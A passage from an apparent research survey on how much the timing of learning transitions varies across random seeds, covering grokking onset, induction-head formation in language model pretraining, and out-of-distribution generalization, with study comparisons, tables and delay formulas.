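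*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, includes 29 runs of a two-layer transformer on the same task. These runs reached 95% accuracy between steps 2,040 and 4,240, a range that implies a CV of about 17%.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained a simple network without attention in ten settings, with five seeds each. The median CV of onset time was 8%. Kataria's text gives 18% as the maximum, but the table for the same ten settings includes one at 68%, where four runs grokked after 350 steps on average and the fifth did not grok. In another setting, all five runs have an onset time of 300 steps, so the CV is zero. Kataria seems to have checked accuracy only every 100 steps, so the figures for the fastest settings are not reliable.

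The highest range of CVs, 22% to 71%, comes from *Marginals Before Conditionals*, which studies a related delayed transition. Each CV is based on only three seeds.

| Study | Seeds | Accuracy that counts as grokking | Examples per update | CV of onset time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 40 | 90% | 2,048 of 3,831 | not given |
| Ootani | 10 | 70% | 16 | about 25%, from the range |
| Truong and colleagues, norm separation | 10 | 99% | 512 | 12% |
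| Truong and colleagues, first passage | 29 | 95% | all | about 17%, from the range |
| Kataria | 5 in each of 10 settings | 95% | all | 8% (median) |

### Why the figures differ

The settings of a training run affect the onset time far more than the seed does. Kataria trained networks in 384 settings and found that generalization came anywhere from 100 to more than 100,000 steps after memorization. The amount of training data had the steepest effect, and doubling it cut the onset time to about a quarter. Stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, also made the onset earlier. By Kataria's estimate, random initialization accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of onset time across all the runs.

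Some settings lie close to a boundary beyond which networks no longer grok. In Ootani's experiments on addition modulo 10, the share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Where most runs fail, the seed determines whether a run groks before training stops, as well as when it does. The spread of onset times among the successful runs is then misleading, because the slowest runs are censored.

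Kataria attributes the 18% figure to closeness to this boundary. Closeness cannot explain the CV of 68%, because that setting had strong weight decay and nearly all the data. The coarse checks and the small number of runs are more likely causes of the 68% figure.

Unstable training also widens the spread. Hu and colleagues had copied an earlier experiment that left out layer normalization, a component that keeps the signals inside a network at a standard scale. When they put it back and cut the number of examples per update from 2,048 to 256, the network learned about 30 times faster and the differences between seeds nearly disappeared. They also removed two stabilizing components from an image classifier that had learned at nearly the same pace from every seed. Runs that took the fast route then needed about 3,530 steps on average, and runs that took the slow route needed about 7,260, with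 a standard deviation of 3,010 among the slow ones.

Researchers can therefore widen the range of onset times by making training less stable. But their findings may not carry over to well-tuned recipes, which developers choose partly because they give similar results every time.

Small samples also explain some of the disagreement. If onset times follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three runs. Two groups of three runs with the same true spread would give estimates as far apart as 22% and 71% about one time in six. With ten runs, the plausible range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

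### A second peak made by the dating rule

In the first-passage study, Truong and colleagues first defined onset in the 29 two-layer runs as the step at which accuracy on unseen sums reached 99%. The runs fell into two groups. Twenty had an average onset time of 3,430 steps, and none took longer than 4,760. The other nine averaged 27,840 steps, and the slowest took 46,880.

The apparent split into two kinds of network disappears when the accuracy threshold is lowered from 99% to 95%, which all 29 runs reached by step 4,240. In nine of them, the weights then shrank too far and grew back, which kept accuracy below 99% and made the recorded onset up to 18 times later. Another two-layer transformer, which had layer normalization, showed no such split in 30 runs.

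The 99% rule would seriously distort a comparison of early and late runs. The nine "late" runs would count as unchanged long after they had learned to generalize, so subtracting them would remove much of any effect of generalization from the estimate. The problem is easy to miss because the standard deviation of the onset times is larger than their mean under this rule, which makes the 29 runs seem ideal for such a comparison.

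A lower threshold also has a risk, since it may count partial progress as a transition. In Kataria's collection, 301 runs reached 85% accuracy but only 287 reached 99%, so the stricter threshold would reclassify 14 runs from transitioned to censored. It is sensible to date the transition in each run under several thresholds and check whether the order of the runs stays the same.

### Changing only the rounding

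Ootani also tested how much a run can vary by chance when its seed is fixed. The number of threads (parallel streams of work) that a processor uses affects the order in which it adds numbers, which in turn affects how the results are rounded. Ootani trained a network from each of 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, keeping the initial weights, the training sums and their order the same.

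In 49 of the 300 pairs, one run grokked and the other did not. With seed 132, for example, the best accuracy on unseen sums rose from 25% to 100% when Ootani switched from one thread to four, while with seed 57 it fell from 80% to zero. Overall, 74 runs grokked on one thread and 81 on four. That difference is well within what chance could produce, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a shift of more than about seven percentage points. Sixteen threads gave exactly the same results as four.

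Moving from a CPU to a GPU had a similar effect. It changed whether the run grokked for 19 of 100 seeds, although 86 runs grokked on one and 85 on the other. The count of 19 depends more on the definition of grokking, ranging from 8 to 23 as the required accuracy varies between 60% and 80%.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how much the seed affects whether a run groks. If it had no effect, the outcome should have differed between the two thread counts for about 115 of the 300 seeds. It differed for 49, so something fixed at the start, such as the choice of training sums, strongly affected the outcome. The seed made much less difference in the graphics processor experiment, which used stronger weight decay. There, outcomes differed for 19 seeds, compared with about 25 expected if the seed had no effect.

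Two runs with the same seed but different rounding have the same initial weights and data order, so neither of those factors can explain why one run groks earlier than the other. Comparing behaviour within many such pairs would therefore control for the hidden traits that a seed fixes, which no comparison between seeds can do.

The twins are still not a randomized experiment, because the rounding can change other things about a network besides its onset time. Ootani also reports whether each run groks within about 1,200 to 1,500 epochs, but not the onset times for the pairs. Some of the apparent failures may be runs that needed longer, in which case the rounding changed their onset times.

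### The first account: weights that shrink to a threshold

One explanation of the delay is that a network groks once weight decay has reduced its *squared norm*, V, far enough. V is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights. A network that memorizes its training data typically ends up with a larger V than one that has found the general rule. Both get the training data right, so errors on those data do little to move the network from one solution to the other, but weight decay keeps pushing the weights towards smaller values.

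The delay follows from a short calculation:

1. At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay.
2. V is a sum of squares, so each step multiplies it by (1 − ηλ)², which is close to 1 − 2ηλ when ηλ is small.
3. After s steps, V has therefore fallen from its value at memorization, V_mem, to about V_mem × exp(−2ηλs).
4. The training updates partly counteract the decay, so V falls more slowly in practice. Truong and colleagues multiply the rate by a measured factor κ, which is about a quarter for their one-layer transformer.
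5. If the network groks when V reaches a threshold V*, solving for s gives

delay = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

In Truong and colleagues' main setting, η is 0.001, λ is 1, κ is 0.252, V_mem is about 11,800 and V* is 2,501. The logarithm of 11,800/2,501 is 1.55 and the denominator is 0.000504, so the predicted delay is about 3,080 steps. Typical runs memorized the data near step 200 and grokked near step 3,000, a delay of about 2,800 steps. This agreement is not a real test, because they took κ and V* from runs in this setting.

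If the law is general, the same two constants should work in other settings. Halving the weight decay should double the delay to about 6,200 steps if V_mem stays the same, and the median onset time in that setting was 7,700 steps. Over 26 runs with other learning rates and strengths of weight decay, the average error was 17.7%, although the longest onset time was 41 times the shortest. The law did worse when the arithmetic problem changed, with an average error of about 70% for addition modulo 53.

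Shrinking the weights cannot fully explain why a network starts to generalize. Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 changes the scores a network gives the possible answers, but in these networks the same answer usually still scores highest. Truong and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the weights must turn away from the memorizing solution. If we picture all the weights together as an arrow, it had turned by about 47 degrees when the networks in the main setting began to generalize. It turned more slowly than it shrank, so the formula for the norm may work partly because weight decay drives both changes.

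The account also suggests why onset times vary more near the boundary where grokking fails. In practice V does not fall all the way to zero but levels off at a floor, which is higher when weight decay is weaker. The delay is then proportional to

ln((V_mem − floor) / (V* − floor)).

If V_mem is 11,800 and the threshold V* is 2,500, then with a floor of 500, lowering V* by 100 lengthens the delay by 3%. With a floor of 2,300, the same change lengthens the delay by 18%, and lowering V* by 200 prevents the network from ever grokking. A small difference between seeds can thus have a large effect when the floor is close to the threshold.

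### The second account: noise that frees a trapped network

In the other account, the memorizing network is stuck in a local minimum of the training loss. To reach the general rule, it must first pass through a region of higher loss, and ordinary training steps that only lower the loss will not take it there.

Noise in training can carry the network over the barrier. Each update normally uses a batch, a small sample of the training data, so its direction differs somewhat from the one the full data would give. Most of these random deviations cancel out, but occasionally several in a row push the same way and the network escapes.

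Chemists use the same idea to explain how heat lets molecules get over an energy barrier. In training, the part of the temperature is played by the learning rate divided by the batch size. A higher learning rate makes each kick larger, and a smaller batch makes it more random. In the simplest version, the average time to escape is

constant × exp(c × height of the rim × batch size / learning rate),

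where c depends on the shape of the landscape. If the expression inside the brackets equals 6, halving the batch size reduces it to 3 and makes the average wait about 20 times shorter. A change in the learning rate would have a similarly dramatic effect. The direction can reverse, however, if the hollow is broad and has only a narrow exit, because noise then keeps knocking the network away from the exit.

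A network in such a trap has the same chance of escaping at every step, however long it has been there. Two identical networks could therefore have very different onset times, and no one could predict from their weights which would be first. This is close to the random assignment needed to compare early and late runs.

This version also predicts a CV of 100%, because when the chance of escape is the same at every step, the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its mean. In the ten runs of the norm-separation study, the CV of the delay was only 19%. A series of small random advances could produce a CV that low, but it would need about thirty equal stages, which is closer to gradual progress than to a single random escape.

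The first-passage study and Kataria's experiments are further evidence against the simple trap. Both used all the training data for every update, so no batch noise could free the network, yet the networks still grokked and their onset times still varied. Batch noise may contribute elsewhere, but grokking does not depend on it.

Ootani's flips support a role for chance, because rounding errors could hardly matter if every network moved steadily towards a threshold set by its initial state. Ootani interprets the flips to mean that the general solution lies behind a boundary so fine that, for some seeds, rounding determines whether the network crosses it. But the flips show that small disturbances can grow, which can happen without a trap.

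Hu and colleagues' results fit either account. They used smaller batches, which made the updates noisier, and the network learned much faster, as the simple trap account predicts. But they restored layer normalization at the same time, which changes how the size of the weights affects the network.

### Hidden states and detours

Hu and colleagues assumed neither account. They took 14 measurements of each checkpoint, including the norm, the average weight and the spread of the weights, and fitted a *hidden Markov model* to the sequences of measurements. In such a model, the system is always in one of a few hidden states, each state tends to produce certain measurements, and the next state depends only on the current one. A doctor who sees only a patient's daily temperature might similarly infer whether the patient is healthy, infected or recovering.

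The model groups checkpoints with similar measurements into states, without being given meanings for those states in advance. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a score that penalizes extra ones, and obtained six for addition modulo 113. They then mapped the routes that the 40 runs took between states.

All runs began in state 1, where they memorized the training data, and reached a low loss in state 3. Hu and colleagues describe three routes between these states: the fastest went directly, another passed through state 2, and the slowest passed through state 5 and then state 2. They call a state a *detour* if some runs succeed without visiting it and more time spent in it is associated with a later onset.

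When runs left state 1, the norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, which was the fastest, and by either 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower routes. In a second task, where a network had to find the three relevant bits among 40, the norm fell early in the fast runs and rose in the slow ones.

The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variance in onset times for modular addition. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not a forecast. They calculated the shares over the whole run, and a run that groks late necessarily spends longer in the states that come before grokking. The drops in norm are not purely early measurements either, because the standard deviations come from a long stretch of training that may include the transition. A proper forecast would use only measurements taken before any run had grokked.

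### Whether a run's early norm predicts its onset

The norm account has much better support for differences between settings than for differences between seeds. In the first-passage study, lowering the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, raised the median onset time from 1,700 to 35,600 steps, a factor of 21. The delay law predicts such a proportional change. This is weak evidence by itself, since smaller steps would slow almost any process. But the delay also rose steeply as weight decay weakened, which the noise account gives no particular reason to expect.

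Kataria found a weaker dependence. Doubling the weight decay brought the onset forward by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the learning rate by about 1.4, where the law would give a factor of two for each. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the runs that never grokked. These slow runs were most common at weak weight decay, so excluding them makes weight decay seem less important than it is.

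Among runs that differ only in seed, the evidence is mostly negative. Truong and colleagues list the delay their formula gives and the actual delay for each of the ten runs in the norm-separation study, and the correlation between the two is only 0.02. Seed 49 had a squared norm of 2,256 when it finished memorizing, while the other nine were all above 3,800, yet its delay was exactly the average of 1,000 steps. Rounding the times to 200 steps would obscure a weak relationship, but a strong one should still be visible.

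The team's method for predicting the delay, applied at the moment of memorization, had an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. Guessing 1,000 steps for each of the ten runs would have given an average error of about 12%.

Across 14 runs from different settings, Kataria also found almost no relationship between the norm at memorization and the onset time (rank correlation 0.06). This may be because the threshold V* scales with V_mem. In the first-passage study, V* was roughly a fifth of V_mem in each of 15 settings of the one-layer transformer. If the same ratio holds for individual runs, a network with larger weights at memorization also has a higher threshold, and the norm at memorization cancels out of the formula.

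How fast the norm shrinks might still matter. Kataria reports that runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, but does not quantify the relationship and elsewhere lists it as a prediction to test. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.81 between the rate of shrinking and the onset time among 20 runs of their two-layer transformer.

That correlation is probably inflated. Truong and colleagues measured the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of V from memorization until just before grokking. Because V levels off, a run that groks late has a longer flat stretch and so gets a lower rate, even if its V initially shrank just as fast. When they fitted a curve that allows for levelling off, the rate had a CV of only 6% across 29 runs. Such a small variation could hardly explain why one run took twice as long as another to reach 95% accuracy.

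The interventions on the norm also don't settle why some seeds grok earlier than others. When Truong and colleagues stopped the norm from shrinking after memorization, none of the runs grokked, but a process can be necessary for grokking without explaining this variation in timing.

The pattern that Hu and colleagues found is the strongest reason to suspect that the early norm matters for differences between seeds. An ordinary correlation can miss this pattern because, when runs with small and large drops are both slow and those in between are fast, the correlation between the drop and the onset time can be close to zero even though the drop predicts the onset well. The low correlations in the other two studies therefore don't rule out this kind of relationship.

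A researcher comparing early and late runs should record the norm in the first part of training and compare runs whose norms changed by similar amounts. Since the relationship between norm change and onset time may be curved, sorting runs into groups with small, intermediate and large drops is safer than fitting a straight line. All measurements have to come from before the first run groks. The norm keeps falling during the transition, so matching runs on later values would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

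If the early norm predicts the onset, the comparison is biased only if the norm also affects the outcome in some way other than through the onset, which is plausible for many outcomes. For example, larger weights tend to make a network more confident in its answers, so a study of how grokking affects confidence would need to adjust for the early norm. If the early norm doesn't predict the onset, the case for as-if random timing is stronger, but some other early trait could still be responsible for the timing. Truong and colleagues cite work by Notsawo and colleagues that uses oscillations early in training to predict whether a network will grok.

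Researchers could use Ootani's method to measure how much of the timing is due to traits fixed at the start. They could train each of many seeds several times with different rounding, then compare the spread of onset times within seeds to the spread between them. If reruns of one seed differ almost as much as runs from different seeds, the initial weights and data order explain little of the timing. If reruns of each seed grok at nearly the same step, the timing is mostly settled at the start, which means that early and late runs differ from the beginning.

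## Language model pretraining: onset times that barely vary

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The best-studied transition in pretraining, the formation of induction heads, happens at nearly the same step for every seed. The spread is about 10% of the onset time, which is no smaller than in some grokking experiments. But in a typical recipe induction heads form within the first few thousand steps, so 10% is a few hundred steps at most, in a run that may last more than 100,000. All the runs may therefore go through the transition between the same two saved checkpoints.

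### What the public collections can date

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Each copy trained for two million steps, with different initial weights and a different order of training examples. For 20 of the runs only the finished model is public, so nobody can tell when a transition happened. The other five have 28 public checkpoints each, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that.

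*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) measured how much information the models' representations carry about nine tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and grammatical relations. For many tasks, the amount was already close to its final level at step 20,000, the first public checkpoint. The study therefore repeated the early training from the same five sets of initial weights and saved 29 checkpoints before step 20,000. Performance improved most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, with only minor differences between seeds. The public checkpoints are thus too coarse to date BERT's syntax transition, when attention heads begin to follow grammatical structure. Other researchers have deliberately shifted the timing of this transition.

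*PolyPythias* is better suited to dating onsets, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes and 154 checkpoints per run. Each step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The first checkpoints are at step 0 and at every power of two from 1 to 512, and the next two are at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues list two other collections: ten public runs of GPT-2 in two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each, and ten runs of the much larger Llama-2-7B, whose 21 checkpoints are not public. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) adds 18 runs, six seeds for each of three architectures. Models with the same seed are trained on the same text at the same step, so a researcher could check whether a data order that delays a transition in one architecture also delays it in the others.

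### The timetable of PolyPythias

Around step 1,000, models of every size in *PolyPythias* stop answering multiple-choice questions at random, and most of their improvement in accuracy comes later. Their representations also start to gain information about grammar and meaning near step 1,000, and the amount levels off near step 10,000.

Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models begin to learn grammatical gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman, and shift suddenly towards a strong preference for male words. A run that learned agreement late would help to show whether agreement causes the preference, but runs with different seeds change at about the same time, and only three checkpoints (128, 256 and 512) lie inside this period.

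Van der Wal and colleagues also fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, as Hu and colleagues did for grokking. The fitted model has five states, and nearly all runs pass through them in the same order. In the smallest language models (14 million parameters), the first change of state comes at step 5,000 on average, with a spread of 700 steps across seeds, and the second at step 38,000, with a spread of 3,500. In the models with 160 million parameters, the first change comes at step 2,000 in all ten runs. For the four smaller sizes, the CV of these times ranges from zero to 14%.

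The largest models, with 410 million parameters, are less regular. Two of the ten runs (seeds 3 and 4) had spikes in their training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and finished with unusually low accuracy. Both entered the third state too early, never reached the fourth from there, and later fell back to earlier states. Their weights began to change in unusual ways long before their accuracy was affected.

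These two runs would make poor comparisons because whatever made their training unstable probably affected much of their behaviour. A difference between them and the other eight would be weak evidence about any single transition. Even without them, the first change of state in the largest models has an average date of 18,000 and a spread of 22,600, which suggests that one or two of the eight runs were very late. Those runs may be worth a closer look, but their late dates could also come from the way the hidden Markov model sorts checkpoints, much as the 99% rule created false late runs in grokking.

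### Models that grow apart on the same schedule

Runs can follow the same schedule and still learn different things. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of five *PolyPythias* seeds at each model size. It measures how much the probabilities assigned to every possible next token differ between two seeds, averaged over 4,662 positions in a sample of text.

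The similarity between seeds goes through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, so there is little to disagree about.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models become more alike as they learn how common each token is, mostly ignoring the preceding text.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they start to use the preceding text, each in its own way.
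4. From step 2,000 on, they slowly become more alike again, and the larger models do so faster. The smallest hardly do so at all.

The fourth phase begins when the models become better at using distant context, which Fehlauer and colleagues take as a sign that induction heads are forming. They suggest that induction heads may stabilize training as well as improve prediction. The evidence for this is only that the two changes coincide, and the warm-up, during which the learning rate is gradually raised, ends at about the same time. Van der Wal and colleagues place its end around step 2,000 in these models. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may affect what they see.

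All seeds share the same learning-rate schedule, so comparing them could separate the effect of induction heads forming from the effect of the warm-up ending, but only if some runs still lack induction heads when the warm-up ends.

### A direct measurement of the spread

The most direct figures come from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small transformers on a billion tokens of English web text. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence again. At each token in the second copy, they measured the share of a head's attention that went to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The head's score is the average of these shares over the sequence.

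To date the transition, Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to the score of the best head at each checkpoint, covering the flat start, the rise and the final plateau. The onset time is the step where the first two lines meet. This is the beginning of the rise, so it comes earlier than a time based on reaching a high score.

The experiment covered six configurations with three seeds each. The published standard deviations of the onset time range from 0.008 to 0.064. They have no stated unit but must refer to base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. In the configuration with the largest batches, the average is 2.910, and 10^2.910 is 813 steps, close to what the paper's formula predicts. A natural logarithm would put the onset at step 18. The largest standard deviation, 0.064, therefore corresponds to a factor of 10^0.064, or 1.16, which is a spread of about 16%. The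 smallest, 0.008, corresponds to about 2%.

| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Typical onset (step) | Spread across seeds | Spread in steps | Steps between checkpoints near the onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 3,000 | 9,800 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 16% | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 7% | 220 | 610 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 2% | 50 | 310 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 50 | 760 |
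| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 70 | 190 |

Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread of any one configuration well, and the differences among the six estimates, which range from 2% to 16%, could easily be due to chance. If all six configurations have the same true spread, pooling them gives an estimate of about 10%, with a plausible range of 7% to 17%. That range overlaps the 12% to 25% spreads found in the better-measured grokking experiments.

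The last column shows that the gap between checkpoints was at least twice the spread across seeds in every configuration, which is a reason for caution. Fitting lines through several checkpoints can locate the onset to within less than one gap, but the fit may still have created some of the reported variation and may also have hidden some real variation.

### A formula for the onset

Batch size and sequence length affect the onset far more than the seed does. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

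onset step = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per step and C the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size brings the onset forward by about 23%, and doubling the sequence length by about 35%. The number of parameters made no detectable difference.

The predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps times the tokens per step, and the researcher chooses the tokens per step. In a stricter test, which predicted the onset step for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the onset step. That is still a good result for a formula with two variables, both known before training begins.

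The formula may explain why seeds matter so little. If the onset depends mainly on how many steps the model has taken and how much text it sees at each step, then runs that differ only in seed should have similar onset times. The seed changes the order of the text, but with two million tokens per step, random batches are statistically very similar.

Small batches and short sequences spread the onsets over more steps. The first configuration in the table has a spread of 3,000 steps, about sixty times that of the fifth. The wider spread makes the onsets easier to date, but it helps less with comparing early and late runs than it seems to. A model trained on smaller batches probably learns other things more slowly too, so the longer gap between an early and a late run may contain no more learning than the shorter gap did with larger batches.

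Aoyama and colleagues also found that the configurations with the earliest onsets did not have the lowest final loss. They leave open whether models that form induction heads earlier end up behaving differently. A comparison of early and late seeds would address this question. Comparing their configurations cannot answer it, because a larger batch changes much else besides the onset.

### Checkpoints that miss the transition

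For the settings used in *PolyPythias*, the formula gives an onset near step 400. Other studies give much later dates. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to steps 1,200 to 2,400, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that the use of context improves from about step 2,000. The dates differ partly because the first rule dates the start of the rise and the others date its later stages. The choice of rule can therefore change the date by a factor of five, far more than the change of about a tenth from the choice of seed.

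Under either date, the public checkpoints are probably too far apart to show the differences between seeds. Suppose the average onset is step 1,500 and the standard deviation is 10%, or 150 steps. All ten runs would then almost certainly form induction heads between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. With an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 40, the chance that all ten form them between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 is about 97%. Runs that form induction heads between the same two checkpoints get the same onset date.

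Some runs would have changed by a given checkpoint and others not only if the average onset fell close to a saved step. If the average onset were step 1,000, for example, about half the runs would have changed by the checkpoint at step 1,000, which would allow a comparison between runs at the same step. By step 2,000, all the runs would have changed.

Other model families have the same problem. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) finds that OLMo-2, an open language model, cannot copy repeated sequences after 1 billion tokens but can by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. Such data can still show the order of events. In OLMo-2 and several Pythia models, the attention head that records which token came before each token forms at least one checkpoint before the induction ability appears. If that head already affects behaviour, researchers should date the onset from when it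 forms, which requires closely spaced checkpoints.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also reports that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model later partly loses its induction heads. The best head's score falls from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, or about step 32,000. Staggered adoption assumes that a model keeps its induction heads once they have formed.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model for 20,000 steps and saved it every 100, because the public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000. With the finer checkpoints, the score of the future induction heads appeared as a continuous rise instead of a jump between two checkpoints. But their data order and hardware differed from the original, so these measurements describe a new run, not the original one. A single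 run also gives no information about how much onset times vary between seeds.

Repeating the exercise with ten seeds would take fairly little compute. Induction heads form so early that each run could stop at step 5,000, so ten runs would total 50,000 steps, about a third of one full Pythia run. Each run would have to follow the full run's learning rate schedule, because a different schedule might itself shift the onset.

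### Evidence for a wider spread

Some abilities can appear at very different points in training depending on the seed, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which examines ten seeds at each of several model sizes. Larger models acquire these abilities earlier on average, and some of the smaller models never do. One test gives the model the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the model passes if its most likely next token is 9.

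The results may differ from those of the other studies because this test dates something different. Aoyama and colleagues measured attention on random sequences, which a model can only continue by looking back. In this test, a model may get the 9 right because it has learned that 9 follows 8. The test also uses a single prompt and dates the onset to the first checkpoint at which the right answer ranks first, so a small change in the probabilities can shift the onset substantially. A brief run of lucky correct answers early in training would count as the onset, as long as the answer was also right at the end.

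Even so, the result is encouraging for the natural experiment. Induction heads help to predict almost any text, so every batch pushes the model towards them. If an ability helps to predict fewer examples, its onset may depend more on chance and so vary more between seeds.

### A fork that the loss does not show

Runs with similar timing can still differ in other ways. Hu and colleagues applied their hidden Markov model to the five MultiBERTs runs with checkpoints and found that the runs split into a group of two and a group of three. The average of all the weights at first rose in one group and fell in the other (the figure caption and the text are inconsistent about which group rose), but later all five runs reached roughly the same average.

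The pretraining loss fell at about the same rate in all five runs, so a check for parallel trends based on the loss would have missed this fork. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two paths might lead to different behaviour on unfamiliar data, since MultiBERTs models are known to differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. This is hard to test with five runs, because there are only ten ways to divide them into a pair and a trio. Even a perfect match between the fork and some behaviour would arise by chance one time in ten.

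Experiments by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that much of the difference between runs is present from the start of training. They retrained MultiBERTs from the original initial weights on slightly different data. They then measured the angle between the parts of two models' representations that carry information for a task, where 0 degrees means a perfect match and 90 degrees means no overlap. The angle was about 60 degrees between an original model and its retrained counterpart, but more than 80 degrees between models with different seeds. Runs with different initial weights can therefore reach the same score at the same step while storing the information differently.

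Comparing early and late runs is difficult here because the comparison needs the seed to change the onset time, and it hardly does. The seed also changes many other things that could affect the outcome.

### How little is left to compare

A small spread in onset times shortens the period in which some runs have induction heads and others don't. If onset times follow a bell curve, the first and last of ten runs are about three standard deviations apart on average. With a standard deviation of 150 steps, that is about 460 steps, or 0.3% of a Pythia run. An immediate effect could still be measurable in this period, but an effect that builds up over thousands of steps would not be, because the late runs would have induction heads long before it had grown.

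A researcher could instead wait until all runs have changed and ask whether those that changed earlier behave differently. Here the difficulty is precision. The standard error of the estimated effect per step of delay is roughly

(unexplained variation in behaviour) / (standard deviation of onset times × √number of runs).

If the onset times are ten times closer together, the unexplained variation stays just as large, so the standard error is ten times larger and it takes a hundred times as many runs to make up for it.

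Later transitions may vary enough in timing across seeds to be useful. In the smallest *PolyPythias* models, the second change of state has a spread of 3,500 steps, so the first and last of ten runs would make the change about 11,000 steps apart. Checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps. But the states describe statistics of the weights, and nobody has tied this change to a particular ability. Van der Wal and colleagues propose looking for such links. They warn that the timing of early transitions, including the formation of induction heads, may be too consistent across seeds to be informative, and that researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

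## Out-of-distribution generalization: runs that never change, or change back

Induction heads form at nearly the same step in every run, which leaves little time to compare runs with and without them. By contrast, some seeds produce models that generalize to unfamiliar inputs and others never do, so the two groups can differ for most of training. But this comparison is harder to trust, because a run that never changes may differ from the others in more than timing.

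### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer added for the task. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

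The copies differed far more on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Across all the examples where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

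McCoy and colleagues tested their models only at the end of training, after three passes through the data. A model with a low score might have improved with more training, or it might never have improved. To find out, researchers need many seeds and a record of each run over time.

### Runs that fall into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of several sizes, using 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on counting through 60. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on adding 40-digit numbers.

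At many sizes, the addition models split into a group that mostly got the longer sums right and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. A mean and standard deviation would hide such a split. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning, where most runs of one recipe scored about 97%, but about one in five fell below the required score, and several of those scored near chance.

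The scoring method might have created the two groups, since one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst digit of each sum, averaged over all the sums. Averaging over all digits would have hidden the rare errors that make a sum wrong. The addition models still fell into two groups. The counting models did too, but less clearly, with the failures spread over a long tail.

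For larger models, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They replaced the last attention layer and the output head, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with random weights. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This *partial reinitialization* takes much less compute than pretraining from scratch, so they could repeat it 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

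When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero. At 10% they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more, and above 20% every run scored around 25% or better. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Much of the split is therefore between models that answer in the required format and models that don't, although some runs in the upper group also recovered some knowledge.

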